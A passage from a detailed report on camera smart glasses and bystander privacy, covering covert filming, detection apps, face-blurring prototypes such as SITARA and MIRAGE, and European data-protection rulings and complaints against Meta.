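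- The Brazilian digital rights group Coding Rights and the consumer institute Idec have asked the authorities to investigate Meta's glasses. Idec says that the cases documented so far mostly involve men filming women to humiliate them, sexualise them or make money.
- In Britain a man pleaded guilty to voyeurism after using smart glasses to record sex with a woman without her explicit consent, according to press reports cited in Doughty Street Chambers' *Through the looking glass*. The court fined him.

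The Sydney videos are strong evidence that men do this and that it harms women, because they show the encounters. But we can't tell from them how common it is among wearers. The researchers looked for videos connected with pick-up artists, so the 60% applies only to those men's covert videos, not to the millions of people who bought the glasses for other reasons. One man may also have posted many of the videos.

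The same sample contains no videos that men kept to themselves, shared in private groups or posted on other sites. A woman filmed covertly may never find out, and if she does, she may not know who the man was. Doughty Street Chambers mentions a police investigation that could not progress because officers had too little information. Counts of complaints and convictions therefore understate covert filming, and a rise in reports could come from more filming, more awareness or both.

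Even if very few wearers secretly film women, they could still film many. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 belonged to a man who secretly filmed one woman a week. Those 7,000 men would make about 364,000 recordings a year. Nobody knows the real proportion. Anonymous surveys of owners would help estimate it, as would platform data on how many uploads come from smart glasses and how many of those draw complaints.

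*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain cited new forms of gender violence when they called for a common EU position on smart glasses. They didn't wait for figures on how wearers behave, which seems reasonable because the harm to each woman doesn't depend on how many other wearers behave well.

### When the wearer is blind

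In the French survey, 78% agreed that smart glasses are useful for helping some people with disabilities, and 6% disagreed. No other statement about the glasses, favourable or critical, got as much agreement. CNIL's innovation team mentions several devices from the 2026 Consumer Electronics Show, including .lumen's glasses, which guide blind people using several cameras and process the images locally. Another product, Hapware, turns other people's nonverbal cues into vibrations on a bracelet.

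It is easier to agree that a device helps blind people than to agree to appear in its pictures, and researchers have studied both questions. In *The AT Effect*, Profita, Albaghli and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,200 people online, who considered a head-mounted display more acceptable when it supported a person with a disability. In *Up to a Limit?*, Ahmed, Kapadia and colleagues (2018) surveyed 62 sighted people and interviewed nine about assistive devices that describe bystanders to blind users. Participants were willing to share some kinds of personal information with a blind person, and more if they had better control over how the device shared it.

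Bystanders therefore seem to accept assistive use more readily, within limits. But both studies asked people about described situations, and a stranger in a real encounter may not know that the wearer is blind. Blind wearers could explain, but they would have to disclose a disability to gain acceptance, whereas other wearers can avoid objections by going unnoticed.

In *"I Am Uncomfortable Sharing What I Can't See"*, Akter, Dosono and colleagues (2020) surveyed 155 people with visual impairments about apps in which human helpers describe photographs. When a photograph included other people, respondents worried more about those people's privacy than about their own. A design that processes images locally and deletes them would suit both the users and the people they photograph, if it worked well enough to replace the human helpers.

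Other people's misuse of the glasses also affects blind wearers. According to Developpez.com's *Les lunettes connectées portent désormais le surnom péjoratif de « lunettes de pervers »*, some owners now leave their pair at home because they fear people will take them for predators. That social pressure may discourage some covert filming, but a blind person who relies on the glasses to find a door can't leave them at home so easily.

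### Whether people do what they tell researchers

In the Chinese survey, up to half the bystanders expected to ask a wearer to stop. The earlier camera studies suggest that far fewer would. At Exeter, no stranger asked a student to delete a photo. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences and that only long trials in daily life could show whether these predict behaviour.

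Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) tested a similar prediction about harassment in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*. They asked young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked sexually harassing questions, and 68% expected to refuse to answer at least one. When the researchers staged such interviews with other women, who believed the interviews were real, none refused. Many women who imagined the interview expected to be angry, but those who went through it were more often afraid.

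This is a good reason to discount the percentages for confronting a wearer, especially when the wearer is a stranger, a manager or a man who won't accept a refusal. Avoiding the camera is easier, so the figures for avoidance may be more accurate, but only for people who notice the glasses. Wearers' promises deserve similar doubt, because the 60% who favoured telling people themselves had not had to do it in practice, for example by interrupting a café queue.

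The surveys remain useful evidence of what people want. A woman who says she would like a choice about being recorded still wants one even if she then stays silent in front of a stranger. Surveys that ask people what they want are therefore more trustworthy than surveys that ask them to predict whether they would speak up.

In *Why Do You Know That About Me?*, Perera, Pantidi and Regenbrecht (2026) studied real encounters between people using glasses with working face recognition, with 54 participants in a public café. In one condition, participants saw only each other's names. In the other, some saw information that the researchers had collected with the face search engine PimEyes, and how much they saw depended on whether they played a paying user, a free user or someone without glasses. After interviewing the participants, the researchers recommended that such systems be based on symmetry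 and consent, so that nobody can learn more about others than others can learn about them.

The café participants had signed up for the study and supplied photographs for the software, so even this experiment can't show how a stranger would react to an unexpected recording. A more direct test would give people near a wearer a quick, anonymous way to refuse, such as a button on the café table, and count how many press it.

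## Asking permission and hiding faces by technical means

A button on a café table could show how many people object to a recording, but it would not remove anyone from it. Engineers have built systems that can remove people from recordings, and these differ mainly in who has to make the effort: the bystander, the owner of the place, the wearer's device or the company behind the assistant.

### Apps that warn of nearby glasses

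Warning apps leave all the work to the bystander. Smart glasses connect to a phone by broadcasting short Bluetooth messages that include a number identifying a company. *New App Detects the Radio Fingerprint of Smart Glasses* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Nearby Glasses, a free app by the sociologist Yves Jeanrenaud that scans for the numbers of companies such as Luxottica. Its range is about 10 to 15 metres outdoors and 3 to 10 metres in indoor crowds. Because the number identifies the company, not the product, the app can mistake a Meta virtual reality headset for glasses.

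Two apps for detecting smart glasses differ on whether the glasses broadcast continuously. ZuckOff's *Camera glasses detector* states that most pairs keep broadcasting while someone wears them. AntiZuck's *Smart glasses alerts for iPhone* states that they do not, and that the app is most likely to detect them when the wearer switches them on, pairs them or opens the case. If AntiZuck is right, a customer who put the glasses on at home could order a coffee without triggering an alert.

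Constantin (2026), in *A Polish developer built an app that detects nearby Meta smart glasses*, calls ZuckOff the first practical way for bystanders to know that someone may be filming them. But neither app can detect whether a camera is running or which direction the signal comes from. If one café customer in 50 wears camera glasses, a room of 30 customers has a 45% chance of containing at least one pair. The barista would get alerts for much of the day and still not know whose glasses had caused them.

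### Opting out by gesture, tag or registry

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025), in *BLINDSPOT*, built a system that lets bystanders tell a camera to blur their faces. They used a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone as the camera and tested three signals:

- The bystander swipes a hand across the face, in one direction to blur it and in the other to undo the blur.
- A small LED, which the bystander can wear as a pin, blinks a code to the camera.
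- A radio tag sends ultra-wideband pulses, which let the phone measure the tag's distance and direction.

The phone blurs the face before it stores or sends the video. It also checks that the signal comes from the same place as the face, because otherwise a prankster could unblur somebody else.

The gesture took effect in about 160 milliseconds but worked only within three metres, which leaves a passer-by about a second to recognise the glasses and raise a hand. A tag works even if the passer-by doesn't notice the glasses. But the radio version took about two seconds, and Help Net Security's *What if your face could say “don’t record me”?* points out that the camera keeps recording in the meantime. Someone in view for four seconds would be unprotected for two of them. Glasses could close this gap by masking each new face until they had checked for a signal, but that would mean blurring faces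 by default.

In a preliminary user study, people strongly preferred the radio tag because it was discreet. But it costs more than the other options and works only if the wearer's glasses run matching software. To protect herself from a few wearers, a bystander would have to buy a tag and carry it every day.

Another way to opt out is to join a registry. In Cardea, an earlier system, people register their faces and preferences in advance, and the camera uses face recognition to apply those preferences. Even people who don't want cameras to recognise them have to provide a faceprint. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou object that the registry creates a central database of sensitive biometric data.

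If people register to opt out of recording, a false match is harmless because it only blurs someone who didn't ask to be blurred, but if they register to allow recording, a false match exposes a stranger who never agreed to it.

### Places that broadcast a rule

A swimming pool or clinic could spare its visitors this effort by signalling every camera to stop recording. *World-Driven Access Control for Continuous Sensing* (Roesner, Molnar and colleagues, 2014) proposed that places and objects carry machine-readable rules, which devices would detect and obey. For example, a code on a changing-room door could switch off the camera. To prevent people from faking rules, devices would use digital certificates to check who issued each one.

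Camera shut-off in certain locations is still far from everyday use. *Real-time privacy protection for smart glasses*, a face-blurring filter announced on a programmers' forum in 2025, listed it among the planned additions. Triggering the shut-off is also difficult, because a camera has to be on to read a printed code, while a radio signal passes through walls and might stop a customer in the shop next door from taking a photo.

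It also matters who sets the rule. A police station could use the same signal to stop people from filming officers. A café owner might allow recording because customers like it, although the barista would prefer a ban. If the rule switches off the camera completely, a blind visitor can't use glasses that guide them to the right door. A rule that only bans saving or sending pictures would still let the glasses process images for navigation.

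### How SITARA hides a face and restores it

With blurring by default, the bystander stays hidden without doing anything. *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2026), by Khawaja, Nabeel and colleagues, presents SITARA, a prototype that blurs faces at capture and can restore them later. The group's code and measurements are in SYSNET-LUMS's *Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses*, a software repository from the Lahore University of Management Sciences. If a customer films the barista, the system works like this:

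1. A program on the glasses finds the barista's face, and a second one marks landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. The glasses blur the area inside those landmarks. They then encrypt the original face and a faceprint made from it, so they save no readable copy of either.
2. If the customer dislikes the blur, a phone app can cover it with a synthetic face that follows the landmarks.
3. If the customer wants the real face, the phone sends the encrypted faceprint and the locked decryption key to a trusted third party, an organisation that holds the faceprints of registered people. That organisation looks for a match and asks the person for permission.
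4. If the barista agrees, the organisation releases the key, and the phone puts the original face back into the video.

The main strength of this design is that the customer has the encrypted face but cannot unlock it, while the third party can unlock the key but does not receive the video. The researchers simulated the third party on a server, so they have shown that the steps work but not that an organisation could run the service for millions of people.

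The design also has the same problem as registries. The barista has to register a faceprint before anyone can ask for permission, and the glasses compute a faceprint of every person they film. Encryption limits who can use those faceprints. But if the third party matched the barista's face to the wrong person, that person would get the request and could approve releasing the barista's face.

The researchers tested the blurring on about 16,500 frames filmed with Ray-Ban Meta hardware and compared it with EgoBlur, a tool from Project Aria, Meta's research glasses programme. The table shows the share of faces each tool found.

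| Scene | SITARA | EgoBlur |
|---|---|---|
| All frames | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| One face | 99.7% | 100% |
| Five faces | 91.7% | 96.9% |
| No movement | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Wearer's head moving | 94.7% | 98.0% |

SITARA missed 4.7% of faces and EgoBlur 2.6%. SITARA scored slightly higher on average precision, a measure that also counts false alarms, but missed faces matter more because blurring an object by mistake harms nobody. EgoBlur has the advantage of processing recorded files, so it can run on a powerful computer, but the unblurred video must be recorded first.

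SITARA ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer. Recording a clip of about ten seconds without protection used 40 joules. Blurring and encryption raised the energy use to 67 joules and the total time to 13.7 seconds, and synthetic faces raised them to 112 joules and 22.9 seconds. The time rose from 10 seconds with no faces in view to 49 seconds with five. In a busy café, the prototype would fall further behind with every minute of recording, although its repository describes it as running in real time. Meta's glasses have an AI accelerator, which the Raspberry Pi lacks, so a commercial version would probably be faster, but it would also have a much smaller battery.

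### What 18 people said about opt-in blurring

*See Me If You Can* (2026), by Khawaja, Rehman and colleagues, asked people to try such a protocol. The researchers recruited nine wearers and nine bystanders through their university. The wearers spent a week with Meta's camera glasses before their interviews, while the bystanders went straight to the interview. Participants recorded short videos, saw versions with blurred faces and versions with AI-generated faces, and discussed them.

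Bystanders regarded the protection as a right and wanted even stronger anonymisation. Wearers liked that it gave them social permission to record and relieved them of some ethical responsibility, but they found the videos visually limiting and wanted to switch the protection on when relevant. The few participants all came from one university, so the interviews show what people object to but not how common each objection is.

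The researchers also found that answering many consent requests is tiring. Bystanders need to know who filmed them, where and why to make an informed decision, but the more of this a request includes, the more the third party learns about people's movements. The researchers suggest sending minimal information first and more only if the bystander asks. That would help people who refuse every request, but anyone who considers a request carefully would still have to reveal more.

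BystandAR, a system from Virginia Tech, infers who has agreed instead of sending requests. It uses the wearer's gaze and voice to identify whom they are interacting with, and hides everyone else. In early tests, it protected over 98% of bystanders and kept over 96% of the data about the people the wearer was interacting with, according to Virginia Tech's *New tech addresses augmented reality’s privacy problem* (2024). Al Aaraj and Markopoulou object that a wearer's attention to someone doesn't mean that person has consented. If a wearer asks a stranger for directions, the system would treat the stranger as a willing participant and leave their face visible.

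### How often a mask would fail

Suppose software detects a face in 99% of frames. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames. If misses were independent, the chance of masking the face in every frame would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. To mask the face completely in 95% of such clips, the software would have to detect it in about 99.98% of frames.

Real misses are not independent, because the software tends to lose the face for many frames in a row when the barista turns away or the wearer's head jerks. Suppose it still misses 1% of frames, but always in runs of 30, each lasting a second. An average clip has three missed frames, so about 90% of clips would contain no run and be fully masked. Each of the others would show the face for a whole second, and a face search needs only one sharp frame. Longer recordings are more likely to contain a run. Ten minutes of video would contain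 six on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 400.

Tracking carries the mask from one frame to the next, so if the detector misses a face in one frame, the mask stays roughly where the face was. Tracking also saves computation. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) ran its detector on only one frame in six and used the movement of pixels to shift the masks in between, which cut the average processing time per clip from 98.5 to 16.4 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy.

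A tracker can't follow a face until the detector finds it, and it tends to fail when the detector does. MIRAGE, which masks whole bodies, covered 88% of each person's pixels in scenes where the wearer's head moved quickly and more than 98% in every other type of scene. Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026) note in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* that BystandAR can similarly leave fast-moving faces exposed between updates. Glasses could hold each second of video before saving it, so that the software could mask earlier frames once it found a face.

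Test results also depend on which people the researchers count. MIRAGE found 97.6% of people when the test counted only the intended subject of clips meant to show one person, and 87.4% when Umair and colleagues counted everyone visible, including small figures in the background. The lower rate is closer to what a bystander can expect, since a stranger at the next table is rarely the subject of the video.

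### What a hidden face leaves visible

Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it weakens the details of a face without removing them all. In *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, anlen and Ivens (2026) write that human rights trainers like themselves used to mock television detectives for sharpening blurry faces, but that AI can now do this. Someone with a list of suspects could also blur each suspect's photo and see which one best matches the blurred face. Covering the face with a solid block of colour prevents both methods.

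Even with a solid block over the face, clothing and body shape can identify a person. Umair and colleagues tried to recognise 20 people from their outlines alone. Software picked the right person about 44% of the time from the raw outlines, compared with 11% for guessing, and 43% of the time after an existing tool had replaced each person with an artificial one of the same shape. MIRAGE covers the whole body with a grey rectangle, which reduced accuracy to 17% for this recognition method and to chance for another.

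MIRAGE can then replace the rectangle with an artificial person, but to make that person move, it sends a simplified skeleton to a cloud service. Because people walk differently, a skeleton can still help identify them. A program trained on the simplified skeletons picked the right person out of 50 in 26% of attempts, compared with 2% by chance and 90% with the original skeletons. A wearer who accepted the grey rectangle would not need to send any skeleton.

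*PrivacyLens* (2024) describes another way to hide whole people. Its battery-powered device adds a thermal camera to find people more reliably, and removes the face, skin colour, hair colour, gender and body shape before any data leaves the device. None of these methods hides the barista's voice, so a video with sound would still contain enough to make a voiceprint.

Stronger masking makes the glasses less useful, especially to some disabled people. A blind wearer who wants to know which friend has come in gets no help from a blurred face, or from a consent request that the friend answers an hour later. The small gallery of friends who have agreed in advance would work better, if the glasses checked it before blurring. A grey rectangle would also hide the hands of someone using sign language. MIRAGE's artificial person could not restore the signs, because none of the 17 points in its skeleton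 are on the fingers.

### Google's face redaction and agents that refuse

Google plans to redact faces in pictures sent with questions to Gemini. This is the most promising protection on a mass-market product because it would apply by default to everyone in view. Stinson (2026) adds in *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public* that Google will not save the picture in the user's Gemini history, so it should not be available for a later search.

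Google has not published a detection rate comparable to SITARA's, but the arithmetic above applies to its glasses too. A question about the cake may need only one picture, so software that catches 99% of faces would leave one in 100 exposed. A long session that sends a picture every second gives the software many more chances to miss a face. Pogorelec also notes that Private AI Compute, Google's secured cloud processing system, is not yet available on the glasses.

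The redaction applies to questions the wearer asks Gemini, but Google's announced protections do not stop the wearer from later uploading a photo or video from the gallery to another AI service.

A company can also make its assistant refuse to say who a stranger is, or to remember anything about people who have not agreed to it. This would deal with inferences that blurring cannot prevent, such as a guess about the barista's health from their absences. According to Pogorelec, Google Play bans apps that use the glasses' camera for real-time facial identification.

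Refusals are hard to apply consistently. If the assistant won't name the barista, the wearer can ask it to read the name badge. If a friend says her sister is leaving her husband, the software has to recognise that this fact is about the sister and leave it out of its memory, while still recording that the friend is having a difficult week. An assistant that refused to describe any stranger could not tell a blind wearer whether the person at the door is in uniform.

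### Keeping only the wearer's voice

Pogorelec reports that Google's glasses by default use directional microphones to focus on the wearer's voice. Such systems usually combine several microphones, and the voice reaches each one at a slightly different time. Software lines up the signals so that the voice becomes stronger and sounds from other directions partly cancel out.

Distance helps too. If the wearer's mouth is 12 centimetres from the microphone and a friend speaks equally loudly from 1.2 metres away, the friend's voice arrives with about a hundredth of the power of the wearer's. Speech recognition may still pick up the friend's words.

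A second method uses the wearer's voiceprint. Google's *VoiceFilter* (2019) described a neural network that takes a sample of one person's voice and extracts that voice from a recording of several people. Its advantage over face registries is that only the wearer, who chose the device, has to supply biometric data. The stranger on the phone would not have to do anything to stay out of the transcript. If the filter ran on the glasses, her voice would never reach the company.

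Keeping only the wearer's voice works well for commands and dictation, but it would defeat the purpose of a pendant that remembers conversations, because it would leave out what the other person said. A wearer who is hard of hearing needs the opposite filter, one that amplifies the other person. Even a transcript of only the wearer's words can reveal what the other person said, as when the wearer asks, "So the biopsy is on Tuesday?"

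### Whether consent can work at this scale

If a wearer films 200 strangers a day and each one spends ten seconds reading and answering a request, the requests would take up more than half an hour of other people's time every day. Bystanders could set standing preferences, as the Lahore researchers suggest, so that their phones respond automatically. But most people never change their settings, so the preset answer would apply to nearly everyone.

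For strangers, then, protection has to depend mostly on a default, and blurring faces is a better default than recording them. If a face is blurred wrongly, the wearer may lose part of a picture, but SITARA's design lets them recover it if the person agrees. Nobody can reliably take back an image of a face that has already spread online. Asking for consent still works with friends, colleagues and others who know the wearer, because there are few of them and they can answer once for many recordings.

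Default blurring protects people only from wearers whose glasses have it. MIRAGE's security model assumes that the wearer has not altered the glasses' built-in software. A man who wants to film women secretly can buy glasses that don't blur faces, or use a hidden camera. Blurring mainly limits what ordinary wearers record unintentionally, which accounts for most recordings of strangers. Manufacturers have little reason to add it, since it drains the battery and spoils videos. The Lahore researchers argue that it would reduce the stigma attached to the glasses, but bystanders can't see whether a pair blurs faces, so they would have to learn which brands to trust.

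The Lahore group suggests relaxing the protection in familiar private places such as the wearer's home and keeping it mandatory in public. This would suit a parent filming a child's birthday, but it would also apply to a violent partner filming at home, and in the Chinese survey by Wang and colleagues, wearers and bystanders disagreed most about a party among friends. It would be safer to attach the exception to the person instead of the place, so that a friend could unlock her own face for one wearer, at home or in a café, and lock it again when she changed her mind.

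## What the law asks of wearers and manufacturers

Manufacturers gain little by blurring strangers' faces, so bystanders' protection depends partly on what the law requires. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any handling of information about an identifiable person, including a picture of a bystander. The United States has no federal equivalent, so Americans rely on older statutes about recording conversations, state privacy laws and, in a few states, rules about faceprints.

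### Where the household exemption ends

The GDPR does not apply to people acting in a purely personal or household capacity. Without this exemption, a parent filming a birthday party would have to tell the guests why they were being filmed, find a legal ground for the video and answer any guest who asked for a copy. If the exemption covers the customer in the café, the barista has no rights against that customer under the GDPR, though other laws still apply.

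The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly in three cases. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden described her colleagues on a public web page. In *Buivids* (2019), a man filmed officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube. Neither qualified for the exemption, because anyone could see what they had published. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner fixed a camera to his house after attacks on his family. It filmed the pavement and the house opposite, and he gave the footage only to the police. The court still refused him the exemption because the camera covered public space.

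The first two cases settle the matter for a wearer who posts a clip on a public account. *Ryneš* is harder to apply to someone who films in the street and shows the video to nobody. The German law firm Noerr argues in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* that the ruling concerned fixed, continuous and indiscriminate surveillance, while people use wearable cameras occasionally and socially. It adds that, under the regulation's wording, the purpose of filming matters, not the location. It cites Sweden's data protection authority, which treats smart glasses like phones and generally permits filming in public until the wearer shares the recording more widely. Latvia's authority has also said that recording in public with the glasses is not prohibited.

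Hamburg's data protection authority disagrees. According to PPC Land, the authority compares a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers' faces, clothes and conversations to the operator of a body-worn camera, and holds that covert recording can also end the exemption. Reuter quotes the authority's conclusion that filming people outside the wearer's close family and friends will rarely be lawful.

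Noerr's argument is persuasive for a single holiday photo, but the longer a camera runs without the wearer choosing what to film, the more it resembles the one on the Czech house. Glasses that took a photo every few seconds all day would record continuously and indiscriminately, though not from a fixed position. The firm also wants the exemption to depend on what society accepts as private use in 2026. That test may not help wearers much, since most Germans in Bitkom's survey did not want others to record them with such glasses.

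### What the EU's regulators expect of companies

Under the EDPB's statement of 13 October 2026, a wearer who shares a photo only with a friend or relative, or uses the glasses for a private translation, is exempt. A wearer who posts to an unlimited audience, or uses the glasses for professional or political purposes, becomes a controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs a legal ground and has to inform the people in the picture.

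The exemption protects only the wearer. The EDPB gives the example of a company whose AI answers a question about the wearer's surroundings by analysing a picture from the glasses that shows other people. That company can be a controller even when the wearer is exempt, and it cannot rely on the wearer to inform bystanders. In the café, Meta would therefore owe duties to the barista when the customer asks the glasses about the cake, even if the customer owed none.

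A company has two likely legal grounds for processing a stranger's picture, consent and "legitimate interest". The regulators doubt that a company could obtain valid consent from people it has no relationship with. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes them on asking later: "Consent obtained after collection, for example following the recording, would not be valid."

Where the GDPR applies, devices that capture first and let the wearer decide later what to save have a consent problem. If a wearer saves a conversation partway through, the other person's agreement at that point does not make the earlier capture lawful. Systems that blur faces at capture and ask before restoring them are less affected, because restoring a face is a new use and the person could still validly consent to it beforehand. The company would need another legal ground for the blurring itself,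 but hiding a face to protect the person is easier to justify than most uses.

A company that relies on legitimate interest does not need permission, but it must pass a three-step test, which the EDPB (2024) set out in an opinion on AI models. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary to achieve it. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Developing an AI assistant can pass the first step, since the regulators give a conversational agent as an example. Training on bystanders' data usually has difficulty with the third step, which depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. People who do not know that a camera captured them will not expect a company to train a model on the recording. According to the October statement, a company would therefore find it "particularly difficult to demonstrate" that its interest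 prevails for AI training, or for other commercial uses beyond the service the wearer asked for.

According to SmarterArticles, the regulators also want better signals that are "visible in many lighting conditions", and suggest shutter sounds, spoken commands, opt-in phone alerts and distinctive frames. Wearers should not be able to disable the signals easily, and the glasses should not record while the indicator is covered. According to a footnote, people can mistake a white light for a reflection or sun glare, which is consistent with the German tests of Meta's light in daylight.

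Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, notes that the statement is preliminary, names no manufacturer and binds no company. It still matters, because the authorities that adopted it can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Irish authority takes the lead on Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. The Hamburg authority can investigate, publish and, in urgent cases, order temporary measures, but it cannot normally impose a lasting solution on Meta by itself.

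### Hamburg's case against the wearer

Hamburg's authority went further than the EDPB on the wearer's duties. At the end of July 2026, the commissioner announced that he intended to ban the use of Meta's glasses in public spaces, according to Noerr. The legal reasoning, set out in the audit published in September, is that the wearer is a controller whenever the glasses pick up an identifiable person and the exemption does not apply, because the wearer chose to switch on the device and point it at the scene.

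For the duty to inform, the authority relies on a December 2025 Court of Justice ruling about ticket inspectors in Stockholm who wore body cameras. The court had to decide which of two GDPR articles applied. A company that collects data from the person concerned must inform that person at the time. If it gets the data from somewhere else, it may do so later, or not at all if that would take disproportionate effort. The Stockholm transport company argued for the more lenient rule because passengers did not actively hand over anything. The court held that a camera collects data directly from the people it films, so the company had to give them the essential facts, such as who was filming and why, at the moment of recording.

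Under the ruling, a wearer who is a controller would find it hard to argue that informing a whole street is impractical. Hamburg wants wearers to add a sign or a spoken warning because a light alone does not convey the essential facts. How the ruling applies to Meta is less certain. Meta could argue that it receives the picture from the wearer and so falls under the lenient rule. A regulator could reply that Meta designed the camera and that its software determines when a question needs a picture.

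Legitimate interest does not help most wearers either. Hamburg's authority accepts that a wearer may have a valid reason to film, but thinks the bystander's interests will usually prevail, because glasses can record without the wearer visibly holding up a phone. Noerr replies that an observer often can't tell whether someone holding a phone is reading or filming, so the test should be whether the person deliberately hides the filming. This is a fair point about phones on a train, but a weaker one about a phone raised to photograph a barista, which almost everyone recognises.

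#### Joint responsibility for AI training

The Hamburg authority's most far-reaching conclusion, as reported by PPC Land, is that wearers lose the household exemption if they leave AI training on, which is Meta's default in Europe. In the authority's view, their data then leaves the private sphere for a purpose of Meta's own, and the wearer and Meta become joint controllers of the bystander's data.

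The Court of Justice developed joint control in cases such as *Fashion ID* (2019), in which an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook then did with it. Under Hamburg's reasoning, the wearer resembles the shop, because Meta would not have the barista's picture if the customer had not worn the glasses. The barista could exercise her rights against either of them, and each would need a legal ground.

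The authority argues that neither has one. Bystanders can't consent to training they don't know about, and they have no account with Meta, did not supply the data themselves and can't object in time. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne allowed Meta to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Hamburg distinguishes that case because those users, unlike the barista, had made the posts public, received information from Meta and could object beforehand.

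The argument against Meta is strong. The one against the wearer is formally correct but harsh, since few buyers can know that leaving a default unchanged makes them legally responsible for training data. The shop in *Fashion ID* was a business that chose to install a button to promote its products. A court might hesitate to treat a private buyer the same way, especially since regulators have made clear that companies can't pass on their duties. Wearers can avoid the question by switching training off.

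#### The narrow case for blind wearers

Hamburg's authority recognises one group whose legitimate interest could outweigh a bystander's: blind and partially sighted people, who may need the glasses to find their way, identify objects and take part in social life. The authority adds that others can often recognise them by a cane, a harnessed dog or an armband. It wants each case decided individually rather than by a general rule. The group is fairly large, as Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland in July 2026, according to PPC Land.

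A barista who sees a customer's cane may understand why they wear such glasses, but cannot tell from it that a camera is running. The reasoning leaves out people whose disability isn't visible, including those with face blindness or memory loss, who have as good a claim to help with recognising a friend. It also doesn't justify using the pictures for training, because a blind customer who asks what is on the counter has a strong interest in the answer but does not need Meta to keep the picture to improve a model.

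### Whether the glasses are illegal in Germany

Opponents in Germany have also used an older rule that could remove the glasses from shops. The TDDDG, a German telecommunications and data protection statute, bans making, selling or owning devices that imitate or are hidden inside everyday objects and are particularly suited to, and intended for, secretly recording other people's private speech or images. Reuter recalls that the Federal Network Agency used the rule in 2017 against Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and an internet connection.

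The organisation HateAid argues that the glasses are a similar case. In August 2026 it filed a criminal complaint against the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers (Fielmann, Apollo-Optik, Mister Spex and MediaMarkt). According to HateAid's *Big Brother auf der Nase* (2026), it filed the complaint with the Frankfurt prosecutors who specialise in internet crime. HateAid wants a sales ban on one model, the second-generation Wayfarer. It would accept glasses that people can recognise as smart, for instance by coloured markings around the cameras, if they also had protection against tampering and limits on recording like those for dashcams.

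The Federal Network Agency sees no basis for a ban because it considers the recording light recognisable. The dispute depends on what "secretly" means. The agency asked whether a bystander could see the light, but if a person sees a white dot and does not know what it means, the recording is still secret from that person's point of view. Soares reports that in a study HateAid commissioned or conducted, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid has an interest in these results.

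The statute's second condition, that the device be intended for secret recording, may be harder for HateAid to meet. Meta can argue that it designed the glasses for music, calls and holiday videos, and added a light so that others would notice. Prosecutors would have to argue that building a camera to look like an ordinary Wayfarer shows the intention. If they succeeded, the ban on possession would also apply to hundreds of thousands of ordinary buyers, if Germans bought even one in 20 of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025. A ban need not mean prosecuting owners, since after the Cayla decision the agency left it to parents to make the dolls unusable.

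On 24 November 2026 the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law, Soares reports. It has also started proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising. The Ray-Ban case protects wearers, but it could also help bystanders, because customers who are warned that filming strangers may be illegal may do it less. The case depends on how the court interprets the household exemption, which is disputed. If the court accepts Noerr's reading, ordinary filming in public does not breach privacy law and there is less to warn buyers about.

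A Dutch court may provide a faster answer. On 26 November, Dutch groups including the consumer organisation Consumentenbond asked a court in Amsterdam to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses, require changes to pairs already sold and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December.

### How a revised GDPR could ease AI training

While regulators were applying the GDPR to glasses, EU governments were negotiating changes to it in a package known as the data omnibus. One change would state explicitly that legitimate interest can be a legal ground for training AI. According to Soares, the European Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to AI training, but the member states' compromise of October 2026 removes it. People would instead rely on the existing Article 21, which sometimes lets a company continue despite an objection.

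Explicitly recognizing AI training as a legitimate interest would change less than it seems to. The regulators already accept that legitimate interest can cover training, and a company would presumably still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. But a company defending its use of glasses footage could argue that lawmakers had endorsed AI training in general, which would strengthen its case.

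The change to the right to object matters more to wearers than to bystanders. A wearer knows about the training and could use an unconditional right with one click. Under Article 21, a person has to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can answer that its own grounds are compelling. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that this would diminish people's control over their data. The barista would gain little from either version unless they knew that a recording existed. But an unconditional right would have let organisations make a simple demand on behalf of many people, and regulators could have proved a breach more easily.

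A third proposal, the Commission's change to the definition of personal data, could remove some bystanders from the law's protection entirely. According to EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*, the regulators strongly urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would significantly narrow the definition. If Meta received a café picture with the barista's face masked and could show that it had no practical way to identify them, it might argue under a narrower definition that the picture was not personal data in its hands. A name badge, a voice or the café's location could still identify the barista to others.

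None of these changes was law at the start of December 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has expressed confidence that existing EU rules can deal with the glasses, although the same negotiations may loosen those rules.

### American rules on recording sound

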